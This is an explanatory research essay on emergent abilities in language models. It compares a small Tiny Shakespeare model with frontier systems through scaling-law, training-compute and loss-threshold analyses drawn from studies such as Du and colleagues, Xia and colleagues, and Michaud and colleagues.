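Under the third assumption, this share shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the result has the same form as the penalty A/N^a in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a simple network had to work out whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1, as in the linear-map task. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, while the total loss fell smoothly.

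Their model also indicates which jumps should be visible. In the Pythia models they measured α at about 0.083. The figures below assume, for illustration, that the most frequent skill takes 100 steps to learn and that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency:

| Rank of skill | Share of predictions that need it | Step at which the model learns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 100 |
| 10 | 0.65% | about 1,200 |
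| 100 | 0.054% | about 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | about 180,000 |

Learning the first skill could visibly change the loss curve, but the effect of learning the hundredth would be too small to see. This fits the bump Olsson and colleagues found, because repeated sequences are common in all kinds of text. They say that learning arithmetic would make only a microscopic change to the same curve. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence that a model is learning everything gradually.

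The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The loss dropped at one model size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes. The quantization model is consistent with this if most predictions draw on several skills, but the researchers acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They had one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could also be noise.

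They also tried to identify the skills directly by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouping those for which training would adjust the parameters in similar ways. In one group, the tokens continued numerical sequences. Baherwani and colleagues later tested numbered lists in Pythia and found that the models learned this skill abruptly. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, whereas the theory predicts −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't support it strongly.

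### Common patterns first

The order in which a model learns is easier to observe. For *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a model with 124 million parameters five times and tracked its predictions of a million tokens. After 100 steps, 99.8 per cent of the tokens it generated were "the", commas or full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5 per cent of its continuations contained "of the first". By step 10,000, it could generally complete a sentence coherently.

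The predictions changed in the same order. Around step 1,000 they most resembled predictions based only on how common each token is. They then came closest to predictions based on the statistics of token pairs, followed by those of sequences of three, four and five tokens. The models learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones.

Hong and Hong's transition belongs near the beginning of this sequence, because it occurred when their model learned to spell words such as "to", "you" and "the", which are among the most common patterns in Shakespeare's plays. Later jumps in training should involve rarer patterns. If the quantization model is right, a method that helps with one prediction in ten million would come very late and have no visible effect on the overall loss.

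Frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which a model learns skills. All the subtasks in Michaud and colleagues' artificial dataset were equally hard, but Baherwani and colleagues showed that a longer context or a less convenient attention pattern can delay or prevent learning. A model might therefore learn a rare pattern that spans five tokens before a more common one that spans thousands. The quantization model also leaves out dependence between skills, such as the induction head's dependence on the previous-token head.

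Later jumps may also be less repeatable. Chang and colleagues found sudden rises and falls in the loss on individual tokens, often at similar points in all five runs, but in the Pythia models the same ability could appear at very different steps depending on the seed. Both results could hold if chance matters more for rarer patterns, and Chang and colleagues did find more variation between runs for rare tokens than for frequent ones. If so, an early transition that recurs in every seed, like Hong and Hong's, would be a poor guide to how consistently rarer abilities appear across runs.

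## How far is a small model from a frontier system?

The transition Hong and Hong reported came early even by the standards of small models, when their model had received little training. The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives an estimate of the training compute (C, in FLOPs) from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), but the result depends on what they meant by 600 "epochs".

### Training compute

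If an epoch was a full pass through Tiny Shakespeare, the model processed 1.1 million characters 600 times:

6 × 3.6 million × 1.1 million × 600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

If an epoch was a single step, and each step covered 8,192 characters as in Hong's 2023 study, the total is about 130 times smaller:

6 × 3.6 million × 8,192 × 600 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations

The second figure is probably right, because Hong and Hong label their checkpoints "Step 0" to "Step 599" and Hong's earlier losses also point to steps.

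At the other extreme, Epoch AI lists the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Several models fall in between. *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models* (Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 165 million parameters, trained on simplified English.

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below Grok 4 |
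|---|---|---|
| 3.6 million parameters, 600 steps | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 12.7 |
| 3.6 million parameters, 600 passes | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 10.5 |
| 165 million parameters, simplified English | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 7.4 |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 5.8 |
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.2 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0 |

A computer that got through Hong and Hong's 600 steps in one second would need about 150,000 years for Grok 4.

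The training compute estimate for Grok 4 is rough, but the gap is so large that an error would hardly matter. Epoch AI grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, and even a factor of 30 is only 1.5 orders of magnitude. The choice of frontier model matters even less. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so using a model trained on that trend one year after Grok 4 would add 0.7 to each figure in the right-hand column.

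Small models also differ enormously in training compute. The largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues tested took about 7 million times as much compute as Hong and Hong's 3.6-million-parameter model, while GPT-3 took only about 430 times as much as that Pythia model. By this measure, the abrupt changes in Pythia are much closer to the 2020 frontier than to the change in Hong and Hong's model when it learned to spell "you".

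### What the models read

AI companies have mostly stopped publishing details of their training data, so GPT-3 has to represent large models in this comparison:

| | Hong and Hong's model | Model trained on simplified English | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.6 million | 165 million | 175 billion |
| Text processed | 4.9 million characters (or 660 million, if 600 passes) | 22 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
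| Vocabulary | 65 characters | 15,000 tokens | 50,257 tokens |
| Context length | 128 characters | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Passes through the data | about 5 (or 600) | 1 | under 1 for most of the text, about 3 for some |

The difference in vocabulary matters for Hong and Hong's result because their model had to learn to put "t", "h" and "e" together, and the transition they report is largely about spelling. In GPT-3's vocabulary "the" is a single token, so the model can't misspell it in this way. The 124-million-parameter model that Chang and colleagues trained was producing "the" after 100 steps, long before it could write a sentence. Larger models mostly skip the spelling transition, though they may go through other sudden changes early in training.

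Hong and Hong's model has a context of 128 characters, or about 25 words. Olsson and colleagues detected the jump associated with induction heads by comparing a model's loss on the 50th and the 500th token, but 128 characters hold fewer than 50 ordinary tokens. The model could still learn to copy over short distances, but it could not learn any ability that depends on a long text. Claude Fable 5 has a context window of 1 million tokens, according to the developer documentation of the software company Box. That is enough to hold all of Tiny Shakespeare, at roughly 300,000 ordinary tokens, three times.

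A model trained on the same text enough times can memorise it. Hong and Hong's model has more than three parameters for every character of Tiny Shakespeare. Five passes are probably too few for it to memorise much, but 600 might be enough, and some of the correct words it produces late in training could then come from memorised passages. Large models have less opportunity to memorise any particular text, because most of their training text appears only once or a few times.

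### Simpler text lowers the threshold

Experiments with simplified text show that abilities don't each appear at a fixed model size, which makes these gaps harder to interpret. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) noted that models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, rarely wrote more than a few coherent words. They asked whether English itself was too complex for such models or whether ordinary training text covered too many subjects.

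They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a child of three or four would understand. To keep the stories varied, each request included a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 basic words, and sometimes asked for a plot twist or a bad ending. Eldan and Li trained small models on the stories, had them complete about 50 story openings, and asked GPT-4 to grade the results out of ten. The TinyStories models in this table all have eight layers:

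| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, width 64 | 1 million | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| TinyStories, width 128 | 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| TinyStories, width 256 | 8.3 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| TinyStories, width 512 | 28 million | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |

The model with 2.5 million parameters beat a GPT-2 model 300 times its size on all three scores. The comparison favours the small models, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages and the test used children's stories. GPT-4 may also give higher scores to stories that resemble the ones it and GPT-3.5 wrote for the training set. Even so, the 2.5-million-parameter model can continue a story for several sentences, which shows that coherent English doesn't require hundreds of millions of parameters.

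Eldan and Li write that consistency "emerges" between widths 64 and 128. With eight layers, the consistency score rises by 2.65 between those widths and by only 0.92 when the width doubles again. With two layers, it rises by 2.34 and then by 2.45, which looks like steady improvement. The apparent jump in the deeper models may just be the steep part of a curve that flattens near the maximum score.

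Depth is a better example of a threshold. In a variant of the experiment, models wrote stories to instructions, such as including a given sentence. A one-layer model of width 1,024 scored 6.09 for following the instructions, while a two-layer model of width 256 scored 7.23 with about a fifth as many parameters. Eldan and Li suggest that following instructions relies heavily on attention across the whole text. The result also fits the finding that an induction head needs a second layer, although Eldan and Li did not look for induction heads.

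Large models wrote the TinyStories data, so some of their abilities may have passed to the small models trained on it. Muckatira and colleagues avoided this by filtering a large existing collection of web pages, books and other documents. They kept only passages in which at least 98.5 per cent of the words came from a list of 21,036 found in recordings of adults talking to children. They trained 36 models with 1 million to 165 million parameters for their main comparison of sizes, and trained their two best models on 22 billion tokens of the filtered text.

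They tested these two models on eight benchmarks covering grammar, common sense and simple inference, without giving any solved examples. They also filtered the benchmark questions through the same word list. The average scores were:

| Model | Filtered questions | Original questions |
|---|---|---|
| 165 million parameters, simplified English | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.54 | 0.57 |
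| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Guessing | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The model did slightly better than a Pythia model six times its size on the filtered questions, but no better than one its own size on the original questions, so the benefit was limited to simple language.

The lead over the larger Pythia model is also fragile. It comes entirely from two of the eight benchmarks, and on the other six the larger model averages higher, 0.63 to 0.58. One of those two benchmarks tests whether one sentence follows from another. The small model scored 0.79 on it and the larger one 0.50. All eight models' scores on the filtered version of this benchmark are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that only 14 questions, or a small multiple of 14, passed the filter. If there were 14 questions, the small model got eleven right and the larger one seven. The safer conclusion is that simplified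 text brought a 165-million-parameter model close to a billion-parameter one.

The ability to learn from examples in a prompt did not appear even on simplified text. When Muckatira and colleagues added solved examples to the prompt, the 165-million-parameter model's average score fell from 0.62 with no examples to 0.54 with four. Most of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed in 2022 relied on such examples. Simplifying the text therefore lowered the threshold for answering simple questions but not for learning from a prompt, or at least not enough to show in a model this small.

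Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned a grammatical rule once the relevant examples were frequent enough in the training data, with parameter count and compute held constant. Michaud and colleagues' quantization model would explain both this and the results with simplified text. Simple text calls for fewer skills and uses each more often, so a small model can learn a larger share of what it needs. A threshold from one of these experiments therefore depends on both the model and its text. To translate it into a frontier model's size, a researcher would also need to know how much harder the frontier model's text is.

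### Why small models are harder to measure

Small models are cheap to train but hard to train well. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of training settings at each model size to get an accurate scaling law. With 16 combinations the results were too noisy, and with 64 a law was visible but predicted larger models poorly.

The reason is that good settings are rarer for small models. Lourie and colleagues picked settings at random and counted how many runs ended within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share was 7.9 per cent for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1 per cent for models with 134 million. The chance that at least one of several random tries lands in this range follows directly:

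| Combinations tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | almost 100% |

A researcher who tries four combinations of hyperparameters at each size will usually compare a badly tuned small model with a well-tuned larger one. Some of the larger model's advantage then comes from being easier to tune, so an ability that depends on loss may seem to require more parameters than it does.

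The range that counts as "near the best" is also wide, at 0.1 bits per character. With about four characters per token, that is roughly 0.28 nats per token, the unit used for frontier models' pretraining loss. Loss on OpenAI's code fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open problems. The two numbers come from different kinds of text, but a slightly wrong learning rate may change a small model's loss by more than OpenAI's improved over several years.

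*Honey, I Shrunk the Language* (2023), a forerunner of Muckatira and colleagues' study, describes models that learned to fill in missing words in simplified text. Pretraining helped models with as few as 1.25 million parameters, but the number of parameters did not reliably predict the loss. The researchers took this as a limitation of scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that poor tuning might be the cause instead, but testing this would require repeating the experiment with a wider search of settings.

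It is not yet known whether the timing of Hong and Hong's transition depends on the settings. Their five seeds varied the random start but not the design of the model, and a different learning rate could move the transition to another step or spread it over a longer period. Checking this with 256 runs would take less than 11 days on one graphics processor, since a model of about this size trains in under an hour.

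### What pretraining experiments leave out

Even a perfectly tuned small model would differ from a frontier system, because these experiments stop at the end of pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that pretraining most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training them. That changed around September 2024, when developers found ways to train models to reason at length. The paper estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though it describes this figure as rough and says it varies by benchmark.

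Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Comparing pretraining runs would not explain why, nor would it account for the roughly half of recent progress that Ivanov attributes to something other than better base models.

Reinforcement learning can also produce sudden gains because, with a pass-or-fail reward, the model has to succeed by itself before the algorithm has anything to strengthen. This doesn't apply to pretraining, where the text supplies the right token however low a probability the model gave it.

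A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a single adjustable number controls the probability p that a model solves a problem, and that p follows an S-shaped logistic curve as this number grows. If each update follows the average training signal, p grows at these rates:

Reinforcement learning: [p(1 − p)]²

Learning from the right answer: p(1 − p)²

The only difference is an extra factor of p in the first formula, because the model receives a reward only in the fraction p of attempts that succeed. When p is small, this slows learning dramatically. In arbitrary units of training time:

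| Success rate rises from | Reinforcement learning | Learning from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 2.5 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 13 |

Under reinforcement learning, the model spends 88 per cent of training time below a 1 per cent success rate, then goes from 10 to 90 per cent success in under 3 per cent of that time. The reward itself causes this jump. All-or-nothing scoring of long answers doesn't, since the success rate p is a continuous quantity.

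A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning would then reach 90 per cent about eight times sooner than one that starts at 0.1 per cent. If the developer stops training in between, the first model will have the ability and the second will seem to have learned nothing, although both initially failed at least 99 per cent of the time. A modest improvement in pretraining could therefore lead to a large difference in the finished system.

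In practice the delay can be shorter or longer. Developers can shorten it by starting with easier problems or rewarding partial progress. It can be longer because training uses a limited number of attempts at a time. If the model makes 64 attempts with a success rate of 0.1 per cent, there is a 94 per cent chance that all of them fail and it learns nothing from them. Real training also changes billions of parameters at once. The calculation shows how a sudden gain could arise, but not how often one does.

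Small models are poorly suited to testing this because their starting success rate on difficult problems is practically zero. They also have little room to reason. Box reports that Claude Fable 5 can write up to 128,000 tokens in a single answer, whereas Hong and Hong's model could not hold three full lines of a proof in its context. Giving small models more room may not be enough. Muckatira and colleagues note that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text, did worse when prompted to write out their reasoning, and they expect their own models to need greater scale too.

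Frontier systems also use tools, and many work as agents, carrying out a series of actions and reacting to the results. These additions can cause a jump in capability without changing the model's parameters. A model that multiplies large numbers unreliably will get them right once it has a calculator, provided it enters the numbers correctly. Repeated attempts have a similar effect when a program can check the answers, as it can for some mathematical proofs. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, a system that makes 100 attempts succeeds 63 per cent of the time, and one that makes 500 succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only a system that makes one attempt and a system that makes 500 might conclude that the model had gained a new ability, although only the number of attempts had changed.

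## Is a jump during training the same as a jump between model sizes?

The main argument for linking emergence during training to emergence across scale is that a model's abilities depend on its pretraining loss, however it reached that loss. Suppose an ability rises above chance only once the loss falls below a certain threshold. A single model would then gain the ability when its loss passes the threshold during training. Among finished models of different sizes, those with a final loss below the threshold would have the ability, and those above it would not. One threshold would therefore produce both the change seen over training time and the change seen across model sizes.

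### From one threshold to two jumps

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues converts a loss threshold into numbers of parameters and tokens. With the constants they published, it reads:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

These constants come from an old and flawed fit, so the results are only illustrative. This example uses a loss threshold of 2.2, taken from an experiment discussed below. No model can get its loss below 1.69, so a model reaches the threshold only when its penalties for limited size and limited data total at most 0.51.

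With unlimited data the data penalty disappears, and the smallest model that can approach the threshold has a size penalty of exactly 0.51:

N = (406.4/0.51)^(1/0.34) ≈ 342 million parameters

Smaller models never get there, however long they train. At 1 billion parameters the size penalty is 0.354, which leaves 0.156 for the data penalty:

D = (410.7/0.156)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.6 trillion tokens

The same steps give the other rows:

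| Parameters | Size penalty | Left for data | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 million | 2.40 | nothing | never reaches 2.2 | – |
| 400 million | 0.483 | 0.027 | about 900 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 0.156 | 1.6 trillion | 9.9 × 10²¹ |
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 0.348 | 93 billion | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 0.436 | 42 billion | 2.5 × 10²² |

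Each row describes emergence during training. The 10-billion-parameter model, for example, gains the ability after 93 billion tokens. Larger models need fewer tokens, which fits the finding that larger Pythia models acquired abilities earlier.

The same threshold produces emergence across scale when every model is trained on 300 billion tokens. The data penalty is then 0.251 for all of them, and a model needs about 2.5 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2. A model with 1.3 billion parameters finishes at 2.26 and lacks the ability, while one with 6.7 billion finishes at 2.13 and has it.

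A model the size of Hong and Hong's would not get close to that loss. Its size penalty alone is 2.40, so its loss on this kind of text would never fall below 4.09, which is almost 1.9 too high. The 4.09 is an extrapolation, because the smallest model in the fit had 70 million parameters, far more than Hong and Hong's, but the formula would have to be badly wrong to close that gap.

The other numbers are more fragile. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the constants fitted them poorly. The original team had rounded the constants too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives another set of constants, for models trained on a collection of web pages known as C4. Applying all three sets to a loss of 2.2 gives:

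| Fit | Floor (E) | Smallest possible model | Tokens at 1 billion parameters | Tokens at 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 342 million | 1.6 trillion | 93 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same models | 1.82 | 819 million | 26 trillion | 72 billion |
| C4 | 1.87 | 1.16 billion | never reaches 2.2 | 137 billion |

The estimates for 10 billion parameters stay within a factor of two, but those for 1 billion range from 1.6 trillion tokens to never, because a model of that size is close to the minimum size that can reach the threshold. Small errors have large effects near that minimum. The calculation raises the gap between threshold and floor to a power of nearly −3, so halving the gap makes the minimum size almost eight times as large.

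### Models of different sizes at the same loss

The derivation assumes that two models with the same loss have the same abilities. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues tested this in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), using OPT, a family of models from Meta. They used 18 to 36 checkpoints from each of six models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens with the same tokenizer. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 74 BIG-Bench tasks after seeing two solved examples.

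When Xia and colleagues plotted average accuracy against perplexity, the curves for the six model sizes largely coincided. At equal compute, however, the smaller models were more accurate than the larger ones, except for the very smallest, and at equal numbers of training tokens the larger models were more accurate. Accuracy therefore tracked perplexity more closely than it tracked model size, compute or length of training.

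On six of the tasks, scores had stayed low until a certain model size and then jumped. When Xia and colleagues followed each task through training, they saw gradual improvement, and they report no phase change in anything they examined. Average accuracy on the six tasks did rise steeply once perplexity fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.08), which looks like a loss threshold.

This result is evidence against treating the two kinds of jump as the same, because the same tasks in the same model family jumped between finished models but improved smoothly within a run. A likely reason is that six finished models give only six values of the loss, while a single run passes through all the values in between. Scores on individual tasks also fluctuated a lot between checkpoints, so a small jump could have gone unnoticed.

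Models with the same overall perplexity could still differ in how well they predicted certain text. Xia and colleagues generated text to which the 125-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The text was grammatical but often made little sense. Early in training, models of all sizes got better at predicting it. The smallest model stayed at that stage, while the larger ones later assigned the text a lower probability.

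### A shared threshold at 2.2

The value of 2.2 comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on one mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and almost the same design. Three of the runs were long, training models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested a checkpoint on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens.

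On eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. These four cover exam questions and maths word problems, with one benchmark of each kind in English and one in Chinese. As in the OPT study, points from models of different sizes fell on one curve.

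Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens. They set the length of each run in advance, so these were finished models rather than checkpoints from longer runs. Models with equal loss performed alike whatever their size. This supports the link between the two meanings of emergence, at least for the eight benchmarks that improve steadily. It doesn't test the threshold, because all 28 models stayed close to chance on the four harder benchmarks. The evidence for a threshold at a loss of 2.2 comes almost entirely from checkpoints of three training runs.

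When Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the exam questions with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, both measures still began to improve beyond chance at about the same loss. The Brier score had already been falling before that, but this can happen without the model learning anything about the questions. For example, a model that is always certain of option A has an average score of 1.5, while one that always gives each of the four options 25 per cent has a lower, better score of 0.75, although neither uses the question. Du and colleagues suspect that the same effect explains how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo removed the jumps from LaMDA's results. If Du and colleagues guessed correctly how those scores were scaled, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing.

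The evidence from the maths problems is weaker because Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match after several steps of reasoning. Those scores could stay near zero even as the accuracy of each step improved. The answer format probably doesn't explain the exam results, because the reading benchmark also used multiple-choice questions with solved examples and showed no threshold.

Du and colleagues examined two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia. Both also followed a common curve of performance against loss, except early in the training of the largest LLaMA model, the 65-billion-parameter one. Neither family can be used to confirm the threshold, because the largest Pythia model never scored above chance on the English exam questions or maths problems, and Meta did not release LLaMA's checkpoints.

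### A bend rather than a jump

A threshold determines where an ability begins to appear, but not how fast it grows. Du and colleagues write the score, with chance set to zero, as a function of the loss:

score = 0 if L is at or above the threshold, and f(L) if L is below it

Here f rises as L falls. In their results it rose gradually, so the curve bends at 2.2 without leaping upwards.

The scaling law fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues can be used to estimate how long the rise might take. Suppose an ability develops fully as the loss falls from 2.2 to 2.1. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.2 after 93 billion tokens and 2.1 after about 313 billion, more than three times as many. Among finished models trained on 300 billion tokens, the loss falls from 2.2 to 2.1 as the parameter count increases from 2.5 to 10.6 billion. The ability would therefore appear to jump if someone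 tested only models with 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, even though tests of many checkpoints would show it improving gradually.

The abrupt changes in small Pythia models took fewer than 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A loss threshold like the one Du and colleagues found cannot explain that speed by itself, because the average loss barely changes in so few steps. There would have to be an additional cause, such as the sudden formation of an attention pattern.

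### When the training data changes

Both studies held the training data fixed within a family. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed one ingredient of training at a time and checked whether the relation between general loss and performance on tests moved. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints. As their measure of performance, they took the model's loss on the correct answer to each test question, which they related to its loss on general text by a smooth formula:

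L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the lowest losses a model trained on that data can reach, and the researchers estimate K and κ from the checkpoints. The curve stayed almost the same when they changed the model's size, context length or optimiser settings, or replaced a transformer with Mamba, a network without attention. Changing the training data moved it substantially.

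A comparison of models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, shows the difference. The general loss is an average over five collections of text:

| Training data | Design | Loss on general text | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | Transformer | 3.58 | 4.04 |
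| C4, general web pages | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4, general web pages | Transformer | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Transformer | 3.41 | 4.68 |

Models with the same general loss can differ greatly in how well they predict correct answers. The two transformers trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 both have a general loss of 3.58, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's educational pages has a loss on correct answers that is 0.74 lower, so it gives each token of a correct answer about twice the probability. On exam questions alone, its loss is 2.24, compared with 5.33 for the C4 model.

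Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results support the claim that models with equal loss have equal ability, but only if the models share the same training data and ability means loss on the correct answer. Their curves continue smoothly even where a model never beats chance. Multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the probability a model assigns to the wrong options, so their formula can't locate a threshold in accuracy.

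Across model families, models with lower loss tend to score higher on benchmarks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 31 models and twelve benchmarks in which scores had a correlation of about −0.95 with loss per character. Loss evidently ranks models well when they differ widely in quality, but the correlation over such a range can be high even if each family acquires a particular ability at a somewhat different loss. Loss averaged over all tokens can also miss an ability altogether. The same paper describes research on tasks with long texts, where ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with scores but perplexity on a few key tokens had a correlation of −0.96.

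This problem could affect OpenAI's proposed thresholds. The company measures every model's loss on the same code, but its training data has changed between generations, so an ability that appeared at one loss in an older model could appear at a different loss in a newer one.

### Losses in different units

The same loss also means different things on different text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to several collections of text. The estimated minimum loss is 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of AI-written textbooks and stories, and 2.40 for RedPajama, which is largely web pages. If those estimates are right, a loss of 2.2 is well above the minimum on Cosmopedia, but no model, however large, could reach it on RedPajama.

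Differences between tokenizers are easier to correct for, because researchers can divide a model's total loss on a text by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this and found that the choice of tokenizer then made only a minor difference.

Comparing unconverted losses can be misleading, as Hong's small Shakespeare models show. Their training loss passed 2.2 somewhere between steps 100 and 1,000, the same interval as the transition that Hong and Hong report. Because the losses are unconverted, this overlap doesn't establish that the small models changed at the threshold Du and colleagues found in models up to 32 billion parameters.

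The match is a coincidence, because one loss is measured per token and the other per character. If a token contains four characters on average, a loss of 2.2 per token is only 0.55 per character. The lowest training loss Hong lists, after 6,500 steps, is 1.11 per character, or about 4.4 per token, so the Shakespeare model never came close to the threshold. Even the converted figures are not fully comparable, because Shakespeare's verse and a mixture of modern web pages are not equally predictable.

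### After pretraining

A model with a lower pretraining loss is not always more capable after post-training, even when the pretraining data is the same. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models with 1 and 4 billion parameters that had each seen 80 billion tokens. After post-training, the two performed about equally well, with the smaller one slightly ahead. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a pretraining loss about 0.13 lower for the larger model. The larger model did better only with much more pretraining. For the 1-billion-parameter models, pretraining beyond roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter helped little and sometimes made results after post-training worse.

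*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports a similar problem in chemical language models. Pretraining loss fell steadily as models and datasets grew, but in some settings it failed to predict how well the models did on later tasks. Ivanov estimates that open-weight models improve each year even at equal perplexity, which is another reason not to expect a fixed threshold in finished systems.

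### What the link allows

Within one training recipe, if the data stays the same and the models have had no post-training, a developer can find a loss threshold in one model and estimate when another will reach it. Du and colleagues' long run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 8 days on 256 graphics processors, while the 32-billion-parameter model took 20 days on 2,048, or 20 times as much processor time. They could have used the smaller model, which began to improve at a loss of 2.2, to forecast roughly where the larger one would begin to improve.

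The forecast would be rough because the loss value of 2.2 is approximate, and a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in training tokens. Using the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.22 after 1.1 trillion tokens but needs 2.7 trillion to reach 2.18.

A developer also has to observe a threshold before using it. The scaling law gives the model size and amount of data needed to reach a loss of 2.2, but it doesn't show that models begin to answer exam questions correctly at that loss. Du and colleagues caution that new thresholds may not exist at larger scales.

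Using a smaller model doesn't always reduce the compute needed to observe a threshold. By the same constants, reaching a loss of 2.2 takes at least 4.3 × 10²¹ operations, with a model of about 3.5 billion parameters trained on about 200 billion tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters needs more than twice as much compute, and one with 300 million can't reach that loss at all. Smaller models can therefore preview abilities that a frontier model acquires early in its training. But if the frontier developer has balanced size and data efficiently, no run with the same recipe and less compute will reach the frontier model's final loss, so none can reveal an ability that first appears at that loss.

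All of these obstacles would apply to a loss threshold from Tiny Shakespeare. Hong and Hong did not identify one, and they trained only one size of model, so they could not check whether different sizes change at the same loss. Any threshold they found would have been the loss per character, on 1.1 million characters of verse, at which the model learns to spell short words. Converting the units would not correct for the difference in text, and no experiment has related that loss to any ability that frontier models still lack.

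Tiny Shakespeare could still help to test the principle. Researchers could train models of several sizes on it and record the loss at which each goes through the transition. If the models went through it at similar losses but at different training steps, that would be evidence that loss governs the timing of this change as well. The loss value would apply only to models trained on the same plays.

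## Which small-model findings recur in larger models?

Researchers have compared several other small-model findings across model sizes. Some hold in models with several billion parameters, while others change in ways that couldn't have been seen in the small models alone.

### Small models as laboratories

Training a small model takes so little compute that researchers can repeat it hundreds of times, as Zhao and colleagues did. Researchers can also choose the training text and save as many checkpoints as they like.

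The Pythia suite already has some of these advantages, because its models of every size trained on the same data in batches of 2.1 million tokens. By step 1,000, the models with 70 million and 12 billion parameters have both trained on 2.1 billion tokens, so any difference between them at that step can't be due to the amount or kind of text.

Researchers can also intervene directly, for example by switching off one attention head and checking what the model can no longer do. This works in any model whose parameters are public, but outsiders can't do it in a closed frontier model.

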